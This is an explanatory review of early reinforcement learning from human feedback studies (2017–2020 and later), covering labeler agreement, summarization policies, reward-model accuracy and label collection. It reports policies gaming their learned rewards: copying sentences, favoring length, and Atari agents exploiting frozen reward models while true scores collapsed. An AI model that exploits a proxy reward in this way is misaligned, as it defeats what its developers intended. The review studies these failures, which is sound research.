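
In the style tasks, the policy continued short excerpts from novels. The researchers had first adapted GPT-2 to fiction by training it on a collection of books. Labelers then chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. They judged only style, and the KL penalty was supposed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

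The results below are for 5,000 comparisons, all between continuations from the original model. Each figure comes from 1,024 excerpts, with three labelers voting on each.

| The policy trained on 5,000 comparisons against | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 88% | 86% |
| A policy trained on the sentiment classifier | 77% | – |
| A policy trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |

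The paper's introduction gives only one figure for the comparison with the original model, 86%, which matches only the descriptiveness result. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives both figures as they appear in the table.

Four times as many labels made no clear difference. Performance dropped only below 5,000 labels, and the evidence for that drop is weak. For sentiment, 2,500 labels were enough, but a descriptiveness policy trained on the same number did poorly, which the researchers attributed to bad luck in the reinforcement learning. They gave no error bars because they had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs.

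The classifier's worse result shows why human labels were worth collecting even where a program could supply the reward. The classifier had been trained on Amazon product reviews, and the policy trained with it made characters in novels talk like customers. In a tense scene at the feet of a man called Gunnar, one continuation begins "I love this. I love this whole room." The policy trained on human choices wrote continuations that fitted the stories better, but they were also formulaic. Seven of its nine randomly drawn sentiment continuations printed in the paper mention a smile, while none of the original model's do.

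A programming error during this work reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have led to incoherent text, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. In effect it trained toward ρ exp(−*r*/β), the fluent text that people would like least. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeler a way to stop the process, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt the assembly line.

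### Why 5,000 comparisons may have been enough

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the style tasks needed so little data because a language model learns about sentiment before anyone labels anything. They cited *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which describes a network trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favorable. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3% of movie reviews correctly, and using all the units raised this only to 92.9%. With a few hundred labeled sentences, the network's representation beat every earlier result on a standard sentiment test. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value made the network write reviews with that sentiment.

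That network was trained only on reviews, where sentiment is the main thing to predict. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) later found something similar in GPT-2 itself. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, they compared the smallest version's internal activity for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. The difference gave them a single direction, a weighted combination of the network's internal values, that also separated positive from negative words in ordinary web text. Pushing the activity along such a direction made the model's continuation of a glowing movie review increasingly negative. A reward model that already has this direction when training starts needs labels mainly to find it.

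The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it in 2019 by training a reward model without pretraining. It also doesn't explain why descriptiveness needed about as few labels. Neither study looked for a direction that represents descriptiveness.

A reward model can also inherit unintended preferences from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every one-token answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. In pairs of reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, the difference between Gemma and Llama shrank with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome.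 With a third base model, Qwen, even that wasn't enough. These models and questions are very different from GPT-2 and cheerful fiction, but a reward model that needs only 5,000 labels still takes most of its judgment from pretraining, including on matters the labels didn't cover.

In the simulated version of the sentiment task, the review classifier supplied the labels, always selecting the continuation it scored highest. Training a policy nearly as good as one trained directly on the classifier's score took 20,000 to 60,000 of these labels, so 5,000 seems low by comparison.

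The two numbers measure different things. In the simulation, the policy had to come close to the best result available, whereas the human experiments measured how often people preferred the policy to the original model. People could prefer a policy 88% of the time even if it were far from the best one. Nobody knows how far this policy was from the best, because there is no true reward for human preferences to train on directly. The comparison with 20,000 labels suggests that little was left to gain, but noisy votes could have hidden a modest improvement.

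The simulation also used a much smaller model, with 124 million parameters, which may have had less relevant knowledge. Its reward model had to imitate one classifier, including that classifier's odd judgments about fiction. People's idea of a happy sentence is probably closer to what a model learns in pretraining. On the other hand, the simulated labeler never contradicted itself, which should have reduced the number of choices needed. No experiment tested these effects separately. The 5,000 figure is best read as the number of labels that produced an obvious change of style.

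Hugging Face reproduced the training curves for both style tasks almost exactly, after replacing some data that had been lost. The reproduction depended on small details. A different implementation of the same optimizer made larger early updates, and with a bigger model the KL divergence in one run peaked at 17.5 nats.

### Summaries that copy

Summarization was harder. Ziegler and colleagues used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as one dataset, and as the other, Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary after the abbreviation TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). GPT-2's training data from the web contained enough examples of this convention that adding "TL;DR:" to a text prompts the model to summarize it. The researchers collected 60,000 comparisons for each dataset while the policy trained.

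They compared the result with several alternatives, including GPT-2 trained with supervised learning to imitate the reference summaries, and a method that copies the first three sentences of the text. Three labelers again voted on each of 1,024 texts.

| The policy trained on 60,000 comparisons against | Reddit posts | News |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised GPT-2 | 97% | 80% |
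| Supervised GPT-2, then comparisons | 80% | 74% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences | 45% | 40% |

Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to those written by people, but they liked the first three sentences of the source text even better, which makes the result less impressive. The researchers called the policy's win over the human-written summaries worrisome. More data didn't reliably help, since the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit.

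The policy had learned to copy sentences. In the next table, the share of copied sentences comes from OpenAI's announcement, and the accuracy figures come from the authors' own judgments of 30 summaries per dataset.

| Model | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
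| Supervised, then comparisons | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Comparisons only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Reference summaries | 1% | 3% | – | – |

The policy was selective about what it copied. It began 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, it almost never copied an opening "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, which weakens the evidence that the policy was being selective.

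One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize information that wasn't in the text and, for news, quotations that weren't word for word. The instructions didn't mention copying. GPT-2 invented or garbled facts in most of its own summaries, but the sentences it copied from the source were usually true, so labelers chose them and training reinforced copying. The supervised models paraphrased, and often swapped names or merged sentences into false ones.

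The KL penalty did little to curb copying. The researchers set β to 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit, with rewards scaled so that GPT-2's own summaries had a standard deviation of 1. Under the formula for the optimal policy, if a copied summary scores 0.2 higher than a paraphrase, its odds relative to the paraphrase are multiplied by about seven on news and nearly 800 on Reddit. A slight preference among labelers was therefore enough to make copying dominant.

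Labelers also rejected the reference summaries, even though the researchers found these accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers concluded that labelers were using a shortcut. Checking a paraphrase means reading the whole article, while a copied sentence is easy to recognize, so a labeler in a hurry can follow the rule given in OpenAI's announcement, "if the summary copies, then select it". Labels had to come back within about half an hour to keep up with the training, which made it hard to notice such habits in time.

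Both explanations can be true, with accuracy starting the tendency and the shortcut strengthening it. Some of the references were also poor summaries. One Reddit author's summary of a long post about a musician reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a careful reader might well prefer three sentences copied from the post. Poor references are less likely to explain the 84% on news, where the references were ordinary prose. Nobody tested whether labelers would choose an accurate paraphrase over a copied but unhelpful passage.

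It is also unclear how reliably the method leads to copying. When Hugging Face ran the released code on summarization, the reward went up, but the policy's summaries looked overfitted and didn't show the copying described in 2019.

### How often people agreed

Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same answer out of four. For each task, they used 100 comparisons between outputs of the original model. Five labelers had already answered these comparisons, and two of the authors also labeled each one.

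| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

Labelers agreed with each other 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The paper's main text mistakenly gives these as the rates at which authors agreed with labelers.

On sentiment, labelers agreed with the authors at least as often as with one another, as expected if they were attempting the same task but making more errors. On summaries, they agreed with one another more than with the authors. A shared habit, such as choosing summaries that copy from the source text, could produce that pattern, but random carelessness could not. The margins of error are wide enough, though, that chance could account for much of the difference.

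Even the researchers, who knew exactly what they wanted, disagreed on almost four choices in ten. One summary may leave out an important point while another gets a detail wrong, and people weigh such faults differently. Collecting more votes averages out some of the disagreement, but it can't correct a preference that most labelers share. The researchers proposed asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead, since two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both are real.

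The same pool of labelers provided the training data and the judgments behind the win rates in both sets of experiments. The win rates therefore show that the policy learned what these labelers chose, which the paper warns can differ from what the researchers wanted.

### A summarization reward from 2,500 rated summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) learned a reward for news summaries at about the same time and from much less data. They wanted to replace ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. For 500 articles with five summaries each, the best version of ROUGE correlated at only 0.29 with human ratings. More than half of the summaries it identified as good were not good according to people.

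The 2,500 ratings came from an existing collection. Each is the average of five crowd workers' judgments of one summary on a three-point scale, so the collection contains 12,500 judgments in all. Böhm and colleagues fed each article and its summary into BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, and trained only a small network on top of it. They tried predicting the ratings directly and predicting which of two summaries had the higher rating, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as in 2017. Predicting the higher-rated summary worked slightly better, with a correlation of 0.505 against 0.487.

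Pretraining made a much bigger difference. With the same ratings and loss, replacing BERT with networks in which only the word vectors were pretrained reduced the correlation to between 0.32 and 0.35. Ziegler and colleagues' paper contains no evidence this direct that a pretrained language model reduces the number of judgments a reward model needs.

Böhm and colleagues then trained two summarizers on the learned reward. One copies whole sentences from the article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.27 for the better of two earlier systems. However, the researchers also gave it a hand-chosen bonus for selecting any of the article's first three sentences, so the higher rating can't be attributed to the learned reward alone.

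The other summarizer picks sentences and then rephrases them. Three people compared summaries of 20 articles from a version trained on the learned reward and a version trained on ROUGE. They preferred the learned-reward version for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version for 15%. Both versions still made factual mistakes of the kind Ziegler and colleagues saw in paraphrases. In one case, a boxer promised to be on time after his opponent had arrived late, but the summary attributed the promise to the opponent.

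Unlike Ziegler and colleagues, they recruited new judges for the final comparison, so it is better evidence of quality, though it covered very few articles. They contrast their 2,500 ratings with the 287,000 article-summary pairs used to train supervised systems. This contrast overstates the saving for the second summarizer, because the part that rephrases sentences had been trained on reference summaries in the usual way.

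## Summarizing Reddit posts with closely supervised labelers

The 2019 summarization policy copied sentences because its labelers kept choosing them, although the researchers wanted something else. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix this mismatch in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Six of its nine authors had worked on the 2019 paper.

The team now sent labelers large batches of comparisons and waited for the answers, instead of collecting labels while the policy trained. After each batch, it trained a new reward model on all the labels collected so far, used that model to train new policies, and drew part of the next batch from those policies' summaries. Working in batches left time to check the labelers' work and correct bad habits.

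### Hiring, training and checking the labelers

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few people to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they saw right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour, so labelers earned nothing extra by rushing.

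For each comparison, the labeler read two summaries and wrote down what each seemed to mean before reading the post. This order exposed summaries that were unclear by themselves, because someone who already knows the story fills in gaps without noticing. The labeler then rated the pair on a 9-point scale, from certainty that one summary was better to certainty that the other was.

The instructions listed six qualities in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The 2019 instructions had favored copying. Under the new order, an accurate sentence copied from the post could still lose if it missed the post's main point.

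Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see which labelers disagreed. The researchers answered some of the questions themselves, showed labelers their disagreements, ran a chat room and office hours, and dismissed the weakest labelers. They also included comparisons between reference summaries and a supervised model's summaries in most batches, to check whether labelers' standards were drifting. The share of labelers choosing each side stayed about the same over time.

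### How often people agreed

On pairs of summaries written by one supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4). Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The 2019 gap between labelers and researchers had disappeared. Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and with researchers an estimated 73%. Labelers had to agree with researchers to keep the job, so these figures show that they had adopted the researchers' standard, but not that the standard was good.

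Some of the remaining disagreement was about what matters in a summary. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary wrongly reports that she has doubts about trying on dresses, but mentions her trouble with the bridal party. The other correctly reports that she fears crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but leaves out everything else. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%.

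Mistakes probably account for much of the rest. If every pair has a right answer and people err independently, two people who are each right with probability *q* agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so 72% agreement means that each is right about 83% of the time. The majority vote of three labelers should then agree with a researcher 78% of the time. In the data, taking the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one label per pair, because they wanted as many labeled pairs as possible.

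The researchers also tried discarding doubtful labels. For each labeler, they found the confidence level above which the labeler's answers agreed with their own 80% of the time. Labels below that level improved the reward model less than the others did, but leaving them out made the model worse. Removing the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

Later data support keeping the doubtful labels. In 2024, Hugging Face reproduced the study with newer models and measured how often its largest, 6.9-billion-parameter reward model predicted the labeler's choice at each point on the confidence scale.

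| Labeler's answer on the 9-point scale | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 79.5% and 76.5% |
| 2 or 8 | 71.8% and 70.4% |
| 3 or 7 | 67.4% and 65.5% |
| 4 or 6 | 58.9% and 58.1% |

Hugging Face took 1 to mean very low confidence and was puzzled by the high accuracy at that rating. More likely, 1 and 9 are the two confident ends of the scale. On that reading, accuracy falls steadily toward the undecided middle, but even the most hesitant answers can be predicted better than chance, so they carry some information.

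### From a supervised model to a policy

Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a TL;DR summary, and kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of these posts concern relationships. The models resembled GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, and the main ones had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each model to imitate the reference summaries. They then used the resulting supervised model as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model, and as the baseline for comparison.

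Labelers compared two summaries at a time instead of four, so the reward model again used the Bradley-Terry loss from 2017. The order of the data and the random starting values of the new output layer affected the result, so the team trained each reward model 3 to 10 times with different random seeds and kept the best one. It then shifted the scores so that the reference summaries had an average score of zero.

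Stiennon and colleagues trained successive reward models on about 10,800, 41,900 and 47,100 comparisons, and the final ones on 64,832. They chose which summaries to compare as they went, without a systematic plan. In their breakdown of the final set, about 44% of the comparisons included a reference summary, and fewer than a quarter included one from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the other summaries came from supervised models, and some came from best-of-*N*, a simpler procedure that samples *N* summaries from a supervised model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

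The researchers trained the policy with PPO on a million of its own summaries. They kept the KL penalty from 2019 but now measured divergence from the supervised model. This stage needs posts but no reference summaries, so they could use a larger set of 287,790 posts.

Like A2C, PPO needs a prediction of the reward, which a value function makes here from the unfinished summary. In 2019, the policy and the value function had shared one network, so early updates to the value function could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model. In a direct comparison, separate networks reached a clearly higher reward but used more memory.

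### Results on Reddit posts

Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which was trained on human comparisons, to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was about 70%. For a supervised model trained to imitate the reference summaries, it was only 43%, even though that model had ten times as many parameters as the smaller policy.

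As in 2019, the labelers who judged these results came from the same pool as those who labeled the training data. This time the researchers also checked the evaluation, and agreed with the labelers on 73% of its comparisons. The win rates are therefore better evidence than those from 2019 that the summaries were good by the researchers' own standard.

The policies also stopped relying on copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by the share of a summary's word pairs that appear in the same order in the post. That share was 46% for the larger policy and 49% for the supervised model of the same size. The smaller policy copied more than its supervised counterpart, 53% against 49%.

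It's unclear how much of this improvement came from better labeling, because no experiment repeated the new training with the old labeling process. The 2020 policies were larger, and they all started from supervised models. In 2019, the policy that started from a supervised model had already copied far less than the one trained on comparisons alone. Summaries that copied a post's opening sentences had beaten the policy in 2019 but did poorly in 2020, which is some direct evidence that the labelers judged differently.

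Labelers also rated summaries on a 7-point scale for coverage (including the important information), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary with even a small claim that wasn't in the post could get at most 5 for accuracy. The policies beat the supervised models on all four ratings, by the most on coverage. The larger policy received the top overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

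### How much of the gain was length

A summary can cover more if it is longer, and the policies had learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons. If *p* is the probability that a labeler prefers policy A's summary to policy B's, the model has the form

ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub> + *c* ln(*L*<sub>A</sub>/*L*<sub>B</sub>)

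where each policy has its own strength *a*, *L* is the length of a summary, and *c* measures how much labelers favor length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term, and the remaining terms give the preference rate adjusted for length.

Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which labelers preferred the policies' summaries to the references by about 5 percentage points, leaving the larger policy at about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size. The team had selected references of 24 to 48 tokens partly so that their lengths would overlap with those of the policies' summaries, which makes the estimate more reliable. In a separate comparison, the larger policy beat both the references and the supervised model at every length tested.

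The 65% is an approximation because the formula assumes that extra length helps every policy equally. On news articles, where the researchers estimated the effect separately, 100 more characters were associated with a gain of 0.14 rating points for the references and 1.28 for the smaller policy. It also isn't obvious that the whole effect of length should be removed, since some of the extra words presumably carried information readers wanted.

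### News articles without news training

Stiennon and colleagues then tested the Reddit policies on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. Labelers rated the summaries on the 7-point scale. The table also includes T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters.

| Summarizer | Summaries it trained on | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
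| First three sentences | – | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5 | News | 316 | 5.92 |
| Reference summaries | – | 314 | 5.54 |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | News | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Human feedback, 1.3 billion | Reddit | 166 | 4.86 |
| Pretrained only, 6.7 billion | – | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

On news articles, the larger policy did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though its summaries were little more than half as long. The supervised Reddit model did slightly worse than a model with no summarization training, so the policy's success on news came from what it learned from the comparisons rather than from imitating Reddit summaries.

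The references were easy to beat, however, since labelers again preferred the first three sentences of the article. Length explains part of this preference, but the first three sentences still scored slightly higher when the regression controlled for length, at 5.68 against 5.54. The researchers suspected an error and looked at a sample of 143 articles. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. This is probably because the references are the "highlights" that news sites display beside a story, which are often written for someone who has already read the headline.

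The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably. When labelers rejected these same references in the 2019 work on news, they were therefore probably right in some cases and not just taking a shortcut. Stiennon and colleagues had chosen Reddit posts for training because copying works so well on news.

### What the reward model had learned

A reward model that agrees with labelers about as often as they agree with each other predicts their choices about as well as another labeler would. The next table shows agreement with a single labeler's choice when both summaries come from the same model, so the reward model can't score well just by recognizing which model writes better summaries. The last two columns show ROUGE (the word-overlap score) and a rule that always picks the longer summary.

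| Source of both summaries | Another labeler | Reward model, 6.7 billion | ROUGE | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| News, supervised on news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The reward model matched a second labeler in every row, including the news row, although it had never trained on news labels. The news result is less impressive, because choosing the longer summary worked almost as well. The paper's main text gives the smaller reward model's accuracy on news as 62.4%, but the detailed results list 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for choosing the longer summary.

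In the third row, agreement drops for both people and the reward model. The trained policy's summaries were better and probably more alike, which made it harder to choose between them, so labels became less consistent as the policy improved. ROUGE no longer predicted people's choices. The margin of error in that row is about six points for two labelers and two points for the reward model, but the reward model's drop is far larger than its margin.

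Other tests checked whether the reward model responded to meaning. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. They preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. The researchers also swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person left or lied. A count of shared words would barely change after such a swap, but the model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases.

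The edits also exposed a bias toward length in the larger reward model. When an improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The appendix gives slightly different figures, 76.2% and 66.0%. When an improvement made the summary longer, the rates in the same appendix were almost equal, at 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the model. A policy trained on these scores would get more reward for length than people would give.

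The reward models scored some artificial summaries too high. The larger model scored a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases, while the smaller model did so in 84.6%. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger model about a quarter of the time. Most of the training posts came from people asking for relationship advice, so the question usually belonged in the summary. Such errors matter because reinforcement learning trains the summarizer to produce whatever scores highest, and heavy training against the reward model did eventually make the summaries worse.

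### More labels or a larger reward model

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8 points.

Going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels takes three doublings, so the 56,000 additional labels added about 3.3 points. Going from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters takes about 2.4 doublings, for a gain of roughly 4 points with no new labels.

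The gain from labels is somewhat larger than it looks, because the held-out labels contain mistakes too. If 83% of those labels are right, as estimated above, a 3-point improvement in the reward model's true accuracy raises its measured accuracy by only about 2 points. The measured gain of 3.3 points would then correspond to a true gain of about 5. Even so, the first 8,000 labels provided most of what the reward model could learn.

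These figures describe only the reward model. The team didn't train policies using reward models trained on different numbers of labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra labels would improve the summaries. A small gain in average accuracy might matter a lot if it removes errors that a policy would exploit, or very little if it comes from pairs of summaries that are nearly tied.

### Reproductions and later use

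OpenAI released the comparisons, and Hugging Face used them to reproduce the main pattern with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. It trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. Accuracy on held-out Reddit comparisons rose from 62.8% for the smallest reward model to 68.9% for the largest, or about 2.2 points per doubling of size, close to the original 1.8. On news, which these reward models hadn't trained on either, the largest reached 68.6%.

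The largest policy beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, but the judge was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, so this figure isn't comparable with the human preference rate of about 70%. The reproduction also had more labels, since the released training data contain 92,858 comparisons, 43% more than the 64,832 in the paper. Bakshi and colleagues report that these data combine the batches OpenAI lists as reward-model training data with one later batch, which probably accounts for the difference. The summaries in the full release come from 81 sources.

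Researchers still use the Reddit summarization task and its labels in 2025 and 2026, mostly to test new training methods. The labels are useful for studying human error, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses the task to test a way of learning from unreliable comparisons. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the comparisons to experiment with generating artificial preference data that protect the privacy of the originals. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the three-stage method from 2020 as the standard to improve on. As the policy changes, they retrain the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to comparisons of summaries that the current policy is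 likely to write.

Later work uses the same Reddit posts without new human judgments. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) trains a Pythia policy against an existing reward model for the task and uses GPT-4 to judge the result. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) trains a model on 10,000 of the posts, using a copy of the model from before this training as the judge that supplies the reward.

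It is less certain that the human labels are still worth training on. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on either these human comparisons or synthetic ones, in which one AI model wrote the summaries and another chose between them. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred summaries, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to fit comparisons without a separate reward model. All three models did worse with 10,000 human labels than with synthetic labels that cost far less. Llama's summaries, for example, beat the test set's preferred summaries 59% of the time after training on human labels and 72% after training on synthetic ones.

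Training on a small number of human labels made Qwen, which could already summarize, worse at summarizing. It won 41% of comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 labels, 42% after 6,000, and 53% after 12,000. This was still well below its best result with synthetic data.

This doesn't show that human judgment is worse than an AI model's, because the summaries also differed. Those with human labels were written by Reddit users and by the language models of 2020, while the synthetic ones came from a newer model. The new models learned to imitate the summaries in their training data before they learned from the choices between them. A fairer test would have people and an AI judge label the same pairs. The evaluation also relied on an AI judge, which Banerjee and colleagues checked by having two of the team label 50 of its summary comparisons. The two agreed with each other on 60%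 of them, and with the judge on 78% and 66%.

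## Keeping the reward model valid while the agent trains against it

A reward model learns from examples of behavior that people have already judged. During training, the policy soon produces clips or summaries unlike those examples, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations. This problem, called distribution shift, affected all four studies from 2017 to 2020. Training also makes high-scoring behavior more common, including behavior that scores high only by mistake, so errors don't cancel out. Training past the point where a higher predicted score means better behavior is called overoptimization.

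The sign of this problem is that the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward, or people's preference for the results, falls. Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal it, because those comparisons show the same old behavior as the training labels. Researchers can check the predicted reward against the hidden score in a benchmark task, but for text they have to collect new human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues did this throughout training by showing labelers two answers from the original model alongside two from the current policy, and estimating how often the policy won.

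Other warning signs are easier to measure. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests measuring how far the policy has moved from its starting model, or how much several reward models disagree about its output. A large value on either measure is a reason to trust the reward model's scores less, but it doesn't show that the behavior has become worse.

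### Atari agents and outdated reward models

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout it, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

Christiano and colleagues explained that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the situations the agent encountered changed as it learned. In Pong, a player that moves at random misses nearly every ball, so early clips show many points lost and hardly any won. This is probably why the reward model learned that missing is bad but not that scoring is good. The synthetic oracle gave these labels, so labeling mistakes can't explain the failure.

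In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested reward models trained on much more data. For each game, they took the reward model from their most successful run with the full schedule of 6,800 labels, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing labels, even though it should have had an easier time learning because it never had to rely on a half-trained reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. In the one run they plotted for each of these three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

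The frozen reward models had learned from labels collected throughout a training run, so the cause wasn't simply a lack of later labels, as it had been in Pong. The labels covered only what one agent had done while learning a good policy, and a second agent could learn differently and find behavior that the first had never shown.

If the annotator keeps labeling during training, they can mark down an exploit once it makes up a significant part of the agent's play, and the next update of the reward model removes the incentive. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. In ordinary training, the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, so agents still found exploits but didn't keep them. This happened especially when the labels contained errors.

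### Online, offline and batched labels for text

Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting labels. In the offline version, labelers judged only answers from the original language model, before the policy started training. In the online version, they also judged the policy's answers as it trained. The number of labels due before the policy wrote its *n*-th answer was

*l*(*n*) = *N*<sub>0</sub> + (*N* − *N*<sub>0</sub>)[1 − (1 − *n*/2,000,000)²]

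where *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number of labels collected at the start and *N* is the final number. At the halfway point, the bracket equals 1 − 0.25, so three quarters of the later labels were already due. If the labelers fell behind, training paused. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time starting again from the original language model and using all the labels so far.

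They then had labelers compare policies trained on the same number of labels.

| Task | Labels | Online policy preferred to offline policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptiveness | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

Online collection made no clear difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that this might be because those tasks need so little data. For summaries, online collection appeared to help, and the researchers noticed that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper gives 71% for Reddit in its introduction and 64% in its detailed results, and doesn't explain the difference.

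Part of the advantage may also be luck. The online policy led by about three ROUGE points on news, but Ziegler and colleagues warn in a footnote that the gap could be "largely noise", since training runs vary a lot and repeating them with human labels is expensive. The same warning applies to the labelers' votes on these policies. With 1,024 texts per comparison, the random error in the votes is only about 1.5 percentage points, but differences between training runs can be much larger. Those differences may also explain why more labels didn't reliably improve the Reddit summaries.

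Although fully online collection appeared to have an advantage, the researchers recommended against it. Labeling, reward model training and policy training all depended on one another, so a bug in any of them stopped all three. To find a fault, the team often had to switch to offline training and back again. Quality control suffered most, because by the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

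The comparison didn't show how much offline collection could improve with better quality control. The researchers had expected online labels to be crucial, so they required the same fast turnaround for the offline experiments.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed a compromise, the batched collection described in the previous section, which freezes the reward model while a policy trains and leaves time to check each batch of labels. They cited work on dialogue by Li and colleagues (2016), who had found in simulation that online and batched training performed about equally well.

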